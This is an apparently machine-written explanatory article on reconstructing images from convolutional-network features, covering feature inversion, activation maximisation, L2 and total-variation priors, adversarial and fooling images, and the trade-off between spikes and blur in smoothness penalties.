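# Reconstructing images from neural-network features with total variation and other simple image priors

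## What it means to invert a network's features

Feature inversion is a way of studying a trained neural network by working backwards from the numbers inside it to an image. A network that recognises objects in photographs turns pixels into a label through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the previous list. These numbers are the network's features, and the list that one layer computes for an image is the image's code at that layer. Inverting a code means searching for an image that produces it. If the search returns something close to the original photograph, the layer has probably kept most of the photograph's content, but if the colours or positions are wrong, the layer may have lost that information.

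"Invert" is a slightly loose term here, because many different images can have the same code. Any image that produces a given code, exactly or nearly, is a pre-image of that code, and the search finds one of many. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the idea to the large image classifiers of their day and added an image prior, a rule that favours some images over others regardless of their codes. Their main prior was total variation, a penalty on brightness changes between neighbouring pixels.

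### AlexNet, layer by layer

Most of the early experiments used AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012 to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, according to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Its input is an image of 227 × 227 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel.

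The first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 × 11 pixels, which move four pixels at a time. That makes (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 stops in each direction, so the output is a 55 × 55 grid with 96 numbers, or channels, at every position. A filter has the same weights at every stop, so one that responds to vertical edges does so anywhere in the picture, and the position of the response in the grid shows where the edge was.

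Simpler operations follow the filters, and each discards information. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood of the grid and discards its position within that neighbourhood. After the first two convolutional layers, AlexNet also rescales the responses relative to one another, which removes some information about overall contrast.

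*Lecture 9* of Li, Johnson and Yeung's Stanford course (2018) lists the size of each layer's output. The last column below, from Mahendran and Vedaldi, gives the width of the image patch that can affect a single feature.

| Layer | Output | Numbers in the code | Patch width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 227 × 227 × 3 | 154,587 | – |
| conv1 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 290,400 | 11 |
| pool1 | 27 × 27 × 96 | 69,984 | 19 |
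| conv2 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 186,624 | 51 |
| pool2 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 67 |
| conv3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 99 |
| conv4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 131 |
| conv5 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 163 |
| pool5 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 | 195 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | whole image |

Mahendran and Vedaldi treat each ReLU, pooling and rescaling step as a separate stage, which makes twenty stages in all. Names such as relu3 or norm1 in their results refer to these stages.

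From pool2 onwards, every code has fewer than half as many numbers as the image. A continuous function from a larger space to a smaller one must give some different images the same code, so exact inversion is generally impossible from these layers. But we can't tell from the count which images share a code. They might be two photographs of the same dog in different light, or a photograph and a field of static.

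The biggest change comes at fc6, the first fully connected layer. The network first flattens the 6 × 6 × 256 numbers of pool5 into a list of 9,216. This loses no information, because the order is fixed and the list could be folded back into a grid. But each of the 4,096 features of fc6 is then a weighted sum of the whole list, with its own weight for every entry. Johnson (2019), in *Lecture 8*, counts about 37.7 million parameters in this layer, compared with roughly 2.5 million for all five convolutional layers in his slightly smaller version of AlexNet. From fc6 onward, no single feature corresponds to a place in the picture, so information about position can survive only in the combined pattern of many features. The final layer, fc8, holds one score for each class, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities.

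### Gradients that reach the pixels

Stanford University's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* describe the whole network as one differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. Training depends on the function being differentiable. The training program runs an image through the network and measures the error in the output. It then uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first, to calculate how the error would change with each weight. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with another image.

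The same backward pass can also compute how the error would change with each input value. Williams (1986) pointed this out in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, published in the year that backpropagation became widely known. A network relates an input, a set of weights and an output, and any two of them can be used to find the third. A forward pass computes the output from the input and weights, learning finds weights from the input and output, and gradient descent on the input finds an input from the weights and output.

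Williams tried this on a toy network that had learned to pronounce seven three-letter words, among them "can", "car" and "war". He made it spell instead of read by freezing the weights, setting a sound as the target output, and adjusting the input letters for about fifty cycles. When he presented a word's sounds one by one, the right vowel letter was often ambiguous until the final consonant, when the letters settled on the correct one. The University of Stuttgart (1995) later built the procedure into its neural-network simulator, whose manual describes a loop that stops once the output is within a preset distance of the target.

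### The objective and one step of the search

For images, write Φ for the part of the network up to the chosen layer, x₀ for the original photograph and Φ₀ = Φ(x₀) for its code. Mahendran and Vedaldi look for the image x that minimises

E(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

The first term, the feature loss, is zero when the codes match. Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² puts layers with large and small feature values on a comparable scale. The prior, R(x), is low for images of the preferred kind, and λ sets its weight relative to the feature loss. The original photograph affects the objective only through Φ₀.

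Suppose the layer is fc6. The program starts with random noise, runs it through the network to get 4,096 features, and subtracts the target code from them. The differences, multiplied by 2/‖Φ₀‖², are the gradient of the loss at fc6. Backpropagation then carries this gradient down to the image. At fc6, each of the 9,216 inputs receives a sum of the differences, weighted by its connections. At a pooling step, the gradient goes only to the position that held the maximum, and at a ReLU it passes only where the value was positive. Each convolutional filter spreads its share over the patch it covered. The result is 154,587 numbers, one for every colour value in the image, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose. The program adds λ times the gradient of the prior and moves the image a small distance in the direction opposite to the combined gradient.

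Mahendran and Vedaldi smooth the path with momentum, a running average of recent steps:

μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E(x), x ← x + μ,

where η is the step size. The weights never change. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used a related update rule and let it run for about 300 steps, which took a few seconds on an ordinary processor for shallow layers and a few minutes for deep ones. Almost all of that time went into the backward pass.

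This search is not guaranteed to find the best image. Φ is a stack of non-linear steps, so E has many local minima, and a reconstruction can be poor because the search got stuck in one of them or because the code lacks the information. The feature loss gives a partial check. If it stays high, the search has not found a pre-image, and the reconstruction is little evidence of what the layer encodes.

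### Why a match is not enough

A two-pixel example shows what the prior is for. Suppose an image has pixels a and b, and the network has a single feature, a + b. The original image, (0.8, 0.2), has code 1, but so do (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (3, −2). The pre-images of this code form the line a + b = 1.

Without a prior, the loss is (a + b − 1)², and its gradient is 2(a + b − 1) for both pixels. If the starting noise is (0.1, 0.5), the sum is 0.6 and the gradient is −0.8, so a step of size 0.25 raises each pixel by 0.2 and gives (0.3, 0.7). The code now matches exactly, but the dark pixel is where the bright one should be. Starting from (0.9, 0.3) happens to recover the original, (0.8, 0.2). Both pixels always move by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same as in the starting noise.

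Adding a smoothness penalty, λ(a − b)², puts the minimum at (0.5, 0.5) for any positive λ, wherever the search begins. The feature-space error, the distance between the two codes after normalisation, is zero. The pixel-space error, the distance between the two images, is about 0.42. The prior has removed the dependence on noise but has not recovered the original, and the result is an even grey because of the penalty, not the code. Other priors give other results. A penalty on brightness, λ(a² + b²) with λ = 0.1, gives a darker image, about (0.476, 0.476), whose code of 0.95 no longer quite matches.

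Williams had already noted that the problem is underdetermined and suggested taking the solution nearest to a given starting point. Linden and Kindermann (1989) independently arrived at the same method in *Inversion of multilayer nets*. They also found that the solution is not unique and depends on where the search starts. Neither paper used a prior that described natural images.

Mahendran and Vedaldi study the ambiguity itself. A good classifier should give the same code to images that differ only in ways such as lighting or viewpoint. A change that leaves the code the same is called an invariance, and reconstructions from several random starts give a sample of a layer's invariances. Mahendran and Vedaldi judge the match in feature space because they want images that differ from the original but have the same code.

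They restrict reconstructions to natural-looking images because a classifier learns only from photographs, and its behaviour on anything else is essentially unspecified. The restriction is sensible, since few people need to know which patterns of static a network confuses with a real object. But they acknowledge that the prior partly restores low-level detail that the network has discarded, so a reader cannot credit every smooth surface in a reconstruction to the features.

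### Two neighbouring methods

Activation maximisation also changes pixels by gradient steps while the weights stay fixed, but it has no target image. It looks for an image that makes one chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name and wrote it as

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

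where h(x) is the unit's activation and ρ fixes the overall size of the input. They applied it to networks that had learned from handwritten digits and from small patches of natural images. For each unit they started from nine different random inputs, and most of the starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them.

The bound on size matters more here than in inversion because a feature loss cannot fall below zero, whereas an activation may have no upper limit. In the two-pixel network, maximising a + b would brighten both pixels indefinitely. With the length of the input fixed at 1, the answer is about (0.71, 0.71). This answer doesn't depend on any particular photograph, so it shows which input activates the unit most but not what the features preserve of a given image. Zeiler and Fergus objected that the method needs careful initialisation and gives no information about a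 unit's invariances.

Their own alternative, DeconvNet, starts by running a real image through the network. The user picks one activation in some layer and sets the others in that layer to zero. DeconvNet then runs the operations in reverse, without a search or a prior. It undoes the pooling, applies a ReLU, and filters the result with flipped copies of the network's filters, layer after layer down to the pixels.

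Max pooling is awkward to undo because it does not keep the position of the maximum. DeconvNet records these positions, which Zeiler and Fergus call switches, while the original image passes through the network. For example, max pooling reduces the two pixels (0.8, 0.2) to 0.8, and the switch records "left", so DeconvNet puts 0.8 back on the left. Inversion has only the value 0.8, which (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8) match equally well.

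A DeconvNet picture from a deep layer can therefore have crisp, well-placed outlines even if the layer's features contain little information about position. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe this as copying the geometry instead of inferring it. DeconvNet helps explain how a particular activation arose, while an inversion that starts from noise tests how much of the image can be rebuilt from only the code and the prior.

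## 2013: class images under a simple pixel penalty

A year before the inversion paper, Andrea Vedaldi and two Oxford colleagues used activation maximisation to look for the image that a trained classifier scores most highly as a given class (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*). Their prior was a simple penalty on the squared pixel values. The resulting images contain recognisable parts of objects, but other experiments from 2013 and 2014 showed that networks also confidently label many meaningless images, which such a weak prior does little to exclude.

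### The objective

With one score per class in the last layer, it is clear which unit to maximise. Simonyan and colleagues maximise

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S_c(I) is the score of class c for the image I, and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squares of all the pixel values. This is the L2 penalty, the same as the brightness penalty in the two-pixel example. Pixel values here are differences from the average training photograph, because the network had learned from images with that average subtracted. The search starts from the zero image, which is therefore the average photograph, and Simonyan and colleagues add the average back at the end.

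Their network was similar to AlexNet but narrower, with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its top-ranked label was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images, slightly better than 40.7% for a single AlexNet.

Each step of the search uses the backward pass described earlier. Simonyan and colleagues also showed that this pass handles filters and pooling the same way DeconvNet does and differs only at the ReLU. There, backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit's original input was negative, while DeconvNet blocks it if the returning signal is negative.

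### Score or probability

The step that turns scores into probabilities is called softmax:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j).

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score S_c rather than the class probability P_c, because P_c can rise when the scores of other classes fall. Suppose three classes each have a score of 2, so each has a probability of one third. If the other two scores drop to −3, P_c rises to 0.987 while S_c is still 2, and the image need not have gained anything typical of class c. They also tried maximising P_c, found the results "not visually prominent", and took this as support for their reasoning.

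There is another possible explanation, which Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, drew from the gradient of the probability:

∂P_c/∂I = P_c (∂S_c/∂I − Σ_j P_j ∂S_j/∂I).

The factor P_c multiplies the whole gradient. With 1,000 classes and no object in the image, it starts at around 0.001, so the search barely moves. The log probability has the same gradient without this factor, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend maximising the log probability instead. On their account, the 2013 trial may have failed because the search was badly scaled, and the other classes' scores may have contributed little to the failure.

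Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" tends to raise the score for "impala" too, sometimes above the hartebeest score. The image then doesn't show what is distinctive about a hartebeest.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function g(I) to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) cancels in the softmax. If g measured how stripy an image is, the altered network would classify every photograph as before, but all 1,000 class images would tend to come out stripy. So an image with a high class score doesn't necessarily show how the network tells classes apart. They suggest that class images from ordinary networks look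 sensible because training happens to make the scores behave roughly like the log-density of real images of each class. When they trained networks to strengthen this resemblance, the gradients became more structured, and weakening it made them less structured.

Papers still differ on whether to maximize the class score or the log-probability. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the score because a high probability does not guarantee a high score. *DAM* (2024), which generates three-dimensional point clouds instead of photographs, got its best results with the log-probability.

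### What the images looked like

A class image from this method shows several faint, overlapping copies or views of the object, with no consistent scene around them. Simonyan and colleagues remark that a single image shows different aspects of a class's appearance. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such images as mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. The recognisable parts include dog faces, cup handles and fox ears, and the ears appear repeatedly across the picture.

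The repetition could mean that the network has learned only local parts, such as the shiny green skin of a bell pepper. But Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that the search could also cause it. Each step changes pixels individually, and adding another patch of pepper skin raises the score more easily than rearranging the whole picture into one pepper. We can't distinguish these explanations using the class images, and the same problem arises with reconstructions from fully connected layers.

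### What the L2 penalty controls

The gradient of the penalty is 2λI, so a step of size η changes the image to

I ← (1 − 2ηλ)I + η∇S_c(I).

The penalty shrinks every pixel towards the average by the same proportion, and the score's gradient then pushes it away. The search settles where the two effects balance, at I = ∇S_c(I)/(2λ), so the final image is a scaled copy of the score's gradient, including any fine-grained noise in it. If the score were a simple weighted sum of the pixels, the image would be the weights divided by 2λ, and doubling λ would halve the contrast without changing the pattern. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so λ can also affect the pattern, but only indirectly.

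The penalty does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. A row of four pixels with values (1, 1, −1, −1) has a single clean edge. If it is shuffled into (1, −1, 1, −1), the sum of squares is still 4. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph turns it into static but leaves the penalty unchanged. A penalty on the squared differences between neighbours would be 4 for the original row and 12 for the shuffled one.

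Nguyen and colleagues observed in 2016 that the L2 penalty amounts to assuming that images follow a Gaussian distribution around the average image. The pixels in that distribution are independent, so an image drawn from it at random looks like TV static. The prior rules out extreme contrast, but everything else about the image depends on the network.

### Changes too small to see

Networks turn out to be a poor guide to what looks like an object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a correctly classified photograph x and chose a wrong label l. They looked for the smallest change r, measured by its L2 norm ‖r‖, that makes the network give x + r the label l while all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised

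c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is low when the network favours l, and adjusted c to find a small change that worked. The first term again measures only the size of pixel values, this time relative to a photograph instead of the average image.

They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet classified them all as "ostrich", though the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

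Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Changes of about 0.06 found by the search reduced accuracy to zero. These changes can also cause errors in a network they weren't made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit collection. Changes made for the first network, enlarged to 0.1, caused 43% errors in the second, whereas random noise of that size caused 2.7%.

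Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the number of pixels, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. If a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. With AlexNet's 154,587 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per input, the sum rises by almost 11. Theoretical work on the phenomenon continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

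A search over pixels can exploit the same effect from any starting point. It can raise a class score with a fine pattern that has no visible connection to the class, and the pattern adds very little to an L2 penalty.

### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images with an evolutionary algorithm, using no photograph. They had hoped to produce recognisable pictures of each class. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. It repeatedly picks one of these images, mutates it at random, runs the mutated image through AlexNet, and stores it under every class for which it beats the current best.

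They encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel starts as random noise and mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a CPPN computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repeated shapes. People had already bred recognisable objects with CPPNs by selecting images by hand, so the encoding could produce them.

The direct images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in them was only 21.59%, but for 45 classes it gave the static a confidence of at least 99%. The CPPN images were bold abstract patterns and reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, slightly above AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it labelled correctly. Many of the patterns included a detail characteristic of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". When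 Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from a pattern, the confidence often fell slightly.

Goodfellow and colleagues replied that such an elaborate search was unnecessary, at least on smaller image collections. They fed Gaussian noise to a network trained on ten classes of small photographs, and the network assigned 93.4% of the samples to a class with more than 50% probability. In their view, the geometry of the CPPN images came from the encoding, which acts as a prior, and noise would have worked equally well.

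Later work also supports them on the larger collection. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both experiments in *SPOOF* and extended them to ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. They also tried a cruder search that starts with a black image and changes one random pixel value at a time, keeping each change that raises the confidence. The table gives the median confidence over all 1,000 classes.

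| Search | AlexNet, 2014 | AlexNet, 2025 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding | 21.59% | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| CPPN encoding | 88.11% | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| One pixel at a time | – | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The direct encoding reached 99.91% on AlexNet with about six times as many trials per class, so the low 2014 figure was mostly due to stopping the search early. The one-pixel method altered less than 4% of the image. Similar failures occur outside classifiers. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) presents single images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scores highly for many unrelated captions.

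*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether "unrecognisable" images really are unrecognisable to people. Shown CPPN images with AlexNet's label and a random alternative, 200 people picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) calculated that agreement was only about 10% when people chose from 48 labels, where guessing would give 2%. It also reported a new experiment with four labels that all suited the image's colours or shapes, in which agreement was 28.5%, against 25% for guessing. People did no better than chance on static that Dujmović and colleagues made by following gradients. The CPPN images evidently contain some visible hints that people can use and the static lacks.

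### Gradient ascent with and without the penalty

In the part of their 2014 study closest to inversion, Nguyen and colleagues followed the gradient of the class probability instead of using evolution, starting from the average training image plus a little noise. Without any penalty, the network's confidence quickly passed 99.99%, but the images were mostly unrecognisable.

They then added an L2 penalty by shrinking every pixel value by 1% at each step. Parts of objects became easier to make out, and the average confidence fell slightly, to 98.591%. Different starting noise gave visibly different images of the same class. Adding a slight blur after each step changed how the images looked. With a stronger blur and smaller steps, many classes never reached 99% confidence, though some of the images were clearer. Yosinski developed these remedies further in 2015.

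The least recognisable images received the highest confidence, so confidence was a poor measure of success. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that real photographs occupy, and an image deep inside it gets a confident label even if it resembles nothing in the training set. The classifier doesn't estimate how likely the image itself is, so the prior has to supply that estimate.

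## 2014: the total-variation objective and how it behaves

In their 2014 inversion paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi combined a penalty on large pixel values with total variation. Unlike the L2 penalty, total variation is far lower for photographs than for static. For most of their inversions, however, they used a squared version, which blurs edges that true total variation allows to stay sharp.

### The three terms

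The full objective is

E(x) = ‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x).

The first term is the feature loss, now with a scale factor σ. This factor is the average length (Euclidean norm) of natural images in a training set. The search works on an image x with a length of about 1, and the program multiplies x by σ before running it through the network. Most layers respond similarly when an image's contrast changes, but the first few have constants tuned to the normal range of pixel values, so the scale matters there.

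The second term keeps pixels within that range. It is the α-norm,

R_α(x) = Σ |xᵢ|^α, with α = 6,

where each xᵢ is again a difference from the average image. With an exponent of 6, a pixel at half the normal limit costs 1/64 as much as a pixel at the limit, and a pixel at twice the limit costs 64 times as much. With the L2 penalty the figures would be 1/4 and 4. The sixth power therefore leaves ordinary pixel values almost alone and acts mainly on extreme ones.

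The third term measures changes between neighbours:

R_V(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^{β/2}.

At every pixel, the program calculates the differences from the pixel on the right and the pixel below. It takes the square root of the sum of their squares, raises it to the power β and sums the results over the image. Standard total variation has β = 1. For colour images, both priors are sums over the red, green and blue channels.

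In the 2016 version, Mahendran and Vedaldi changed the pixel penalty because treating the channels separately could slightly bias the colours. A pure red of (100, 0, 0) has the same length as a grey of about (58, 58, 58), but its sixth-power penalty is nine times as high. The new version applies the sixth power to the length of the colour vector, so both colours get the same penalty. It also sets a hard limit on this length, but the soft penalty is still needed because many pixels drifted to the maximum without it.

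### Setting the weights

If the priors are too weak, the result is an image with an accurate code that barely resembles a photograph. If they are too strong, the code no longer matches. Mahendran and Vedaldi give a formula for a reasonable starting value of each weight:

λ_α ≈ σ^α / (HWB^α) and λ_V ≈ σ^β / (HW(aB)^β).

H and W are the height and width of the image, B is the limit of the normal pixel range (128 in most networks), and a is the typical difference between neighbouring pixels as a fraction of B, with a suggested value of 1%. These weights make each penalty about 1 for an image at the expected scale, so the penalties are comparable with the normalised feature loss, which should lie between 0 and 1.

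They set λ_α to 2.16 × 10⁸ throughout. For a 227 × 227 pixel image, this corresponds to a σ of about 19,000. A typical pixel value would then be 49 brightness levels from the average, which is plausible for photographs. With the same σ and β = 2, the second formula gives a λ_V of about 4,300, but they used values of 0.5, 5 and 50, so the formula had little influence on the final choice. They chose λ_V for each layer by comparing feature errors and looking at the reconstructions, giving priority to appearance because the method is meant to produce images people can interpret.

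The 2016 version moves the adjustable weight to the feature loss:

E(x) = R_α(x) + R_V(x) + C × feature loss.

Here Mahendran and Vedaldi divide each prior by its typical value, so both are around 1 for a reasonable image. The defaults are α = 6, β = 2 and B = 80, where B is now the typical length of a pixel's colour vector. The hard limit is 2B, or 160, and the typical difference between neighbours is B/6.5, or about 12. Only C changes from layer to layer, and raising it weakens the prior, which is the opposite of the effect of raising λ_V in the 2014 version.

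| AlexNet stages | λ_V (2014) | C (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 to relu2 | 0.5 | 300 |
| pool2 to relu3 | 5 | 300 |
| conv4 to relu4 | 5 | 100 |
| conv5 to relu5 | 50 | 20 |
| pool5 to fc8 | 50 | 1 |

Strengthening the prior increases feature-space error much less at deep layers than at shallow ones. In 2014, raising λ_V from 0.5 to 50 increased the average error from 10.0% to 40.8% at conv1, but only from 5.3% to 8.5% at fc8. Using a stronger prior for deeper layers is therefore reasonable, but it makes the layers harder to compare. From conv1 to fc8, the smoothness penalty becomes 100 times stronger (or 300 times relative to the feature loss in the 2016 version), so some of the increasing blur in the reconstructions comes from the settings and not the features.

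### The search

In their 2014 search, which used momentum, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the step size fixed for a few hundred steps, then divided it by ten and continued until the image stopped changing.

The 2016 version is a variant of AdaGrad, a method that gives every pixel value its own step size:

η = 1 / (1/η₀ + √G).

G is a running total of that pixel value's squared gradients, with the older terms multiplied by 0.9 at each step. When the gradients are large, √G dominates, so a pixel value with ten times the gradient moves about as far as the others. The initial step size, η₀, is 0.01B²/α, or about 10.7. That is a hundredth of the step size at which the pixel penalty alone would return a pixel at the typical value B to the average in one step. After every step, the program moves any value outside the hard limit back to it. The default is 300 steps, which Mahendran and Vedaldi describe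 as conservative. They also tried L-BFGS-B, which uses estimates of the objective's curvature and works well for generating textures, but it showed no significant benefit for inversion in preliminary tests.

An early test of the objective used HOG, a hand-designed image description that records the directions of edges in each small cell of a picture. Carl Vondrick and colleagues had built HOGgle, a program trained to turn HOG descriptions back into images. They had also tried a direct search similar to Mahendran and Vedaldi's and found it no better than HOGgle. With β = 2 and λ_V = 5, Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced the average error on 100 photographs from HOGgle's 66% to 28%. Their search took about a minute per image, while HOGgle took two or three seconds. They attribute the improvement to the choice of prior and to exact gradients, which they obtained by rewriting HOG as a small convolutional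 network, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### A penalty for removing noise

Total variation came from image restoration, where Rudin, Osher and Fatemi introduced it in 1992, as Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) recount in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*. In a common form of noise removal, the program starts with a noisy image g and looks for the image u that minimises

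‖u − g‖² + λ × TV(u).

The first term keeps u close to the noisy image, and the second reduces unnecessary changes between neighbours.

The difficulty is to remove noise without blurring edges, and the exponent β determines how well a penalty does this. Suppose brightness along a row rises from 0 to h in n equal steps. Each step is h/n, so the cost is

n × (h/n)^β = h^β n^{1−β}.

At β = 1 the penalty is h for any n, and at β = 2 it is h²/n. The table gives the penalty for a rise of 12 brightness levels.

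| Width of the rise | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 3.5 | 12 | 41.6 | 144 |
| 4 pixels | 6.9 | 12 | 20.8 | 36 |
| 12 pixels | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

True total variation penalises a sharp edge and a gradual slope equally, so blurring a sharp edge in the noisy image does not lower the penalty. With β = 2, the penalty for the sharp edge is twelve times that for the slope.

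The objective penalizes noise heavily at either exponent. If one pixel in a flat area is raised by h, its differences to the right and below are both h, which contributes √2 h at β = 1. The pixel to its left and the pixel above each add another h. The total penalty is (2 + √2)h, or about 3.4h, compared with h for each pixel along a straight edge of the same height. At β = 2, the total for the raised pixel is 2h² + h² + h² = 4h².

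The exponents also differ in their effect on small variations. If two neighbours along a row differ by d, the slope of |d| is 1 or −1, so total variation reduces a difference of 0.1 as strongly as a difference of 100. It often removes small differences altogether, which tends to leave flat patches with sharp borders. The slope of d² is 2d, so the quadratic penalty acts strongly on large differences and hardly at all on small ones.

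True total variation is harder to minimise than the quadratic penalty, however. Its gradient involves dividing by the size of the local change, which is zero in a flat area, while the quadratic penalty's gradient has no such division. Baust and colleagues describe fixing this by adding a small constant to the denominator or by using specialised algorithms that avoid the division.

### Spikes at β = 1

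Noise removal has a measurement for every pixel, but an inversion may have much less information, because pooling and large filter steps pass on only some of the responses. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet's norm1 stage with β = 1, they found isolated spikes at the sampled positions.

To see why, suppose the code requires one pixel to be h brighter than a flat background but does not constrain the surrounding pixels. A soft bump or a larger bright patch would look natural. The table compares these with a spike at that pixel alone.

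| Shape | Cost at β = 1 | Cost at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel raised by h | 3.41h | 4h² |
| The same pixel, with its four neighbours raised by h/4 | 4.70h | 3h² |
| A block of 4 × 4 pixels raised by h | 15.41h | 16h² |

At β = 1, the bare spike has the lowest penalty of the three. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain why. If brightness only rises along a path from one sample to another, total variation depends only on the total change, so a sharp jump has the same penalty as a gradual slope. In two dimensions, the penalty for a jump also grows with the length of the boundary around it, so it is lowest when that boundary is as short as possible. Total variation therefore produces spikes when the data are sparse, even though it preserves edges in noise removal.

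Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that the same problem occurs when a program fills in an image from scattered pixels, and they cite an example from Chen, Ranftl and Pock's 2014 paper, *A bi-level view of inpainting*. *A bi-level view of inpainting* also states that a quadratic penalty smooths edges too much, while exact total variation tends to give piecewise-constant images.

Lowering β below 1 makes the spikes worse, because it penalises a single jump less than a slope, as the first column of the ramp table shows. Such penalties do match real photographs better than total variation does, since most neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly equal and a few differ greatly. The prior that best matches the gradients of natural images is therefore not the best one for inversion.

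### Blur at β = 2

With β = 2, the bump in the table has a lower penalty than the bare spike, and the spikes disappear from the reconstructions. Edges blur for the same reason. A jump of 100 brightness levels adds 10,000 to the penalty if it falls between two pixels but only 1,000 if it is spread evenly over ten steps, so a reconstruction has a sharp edge only if the features require one. Where the features don't constrain a pixel, the penalty is lowest when the pixel equals the average of its four neighbours. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the result as washed out. In 2016 they also showed a reconstruction with β = 1.5, which removed the spikes too but was still blurrier than with β = 1.

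Experiments on filling in missing pixels suggest that giving up true total variation may not make reconstructions much worse. Chen and colleagues reconstructed three standard test images from about 5% of their pixels, choosing the most useful pixels separately for each penalty. A slightly smoothed form of total variation was no better than the quadratic penalty and took longer to compute. A penalty on curvature, which uses a wider neighbourhood around each pixel, gave clear improvements. When the known pixels were random instead, a prior learned from images gave the best reconstruction. But these experiments started from exact pixel values, which aren't available in an inversion.

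Even the quadratic penalty can leave mild spikes around isolated pixels. In the continuous version of the problem, a peak of height h that falls away logarithmically from radius r to radius R costs

2πh² / ln(R/r),

which shrinks towards zero as the tip of the peak gets narrower. Chizhov and Weickert (2026), in *Optimising Inpainting Data with Delaunay Averages*, show these logarithmic peaks in images filled in from 0.3% of their pixels, along with the familiar washed-out look. They replaced the individual pixel values with average colours over small triangles, which removed the peaks. On six large photographs, with a comparable amount of stored data, the mean squared error fell by 45.2% on average.

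This may help explain why β = 2 is enough to remove visible spikes from inversions. A feature in AlexNet's first layer depends on an 11 × 11 patch of pixels, so it constrains an area instead of a single point. The parallel is loose, though, because many filters respond to edges and carry little information about average brightness.

### A quadratic penalty under another name

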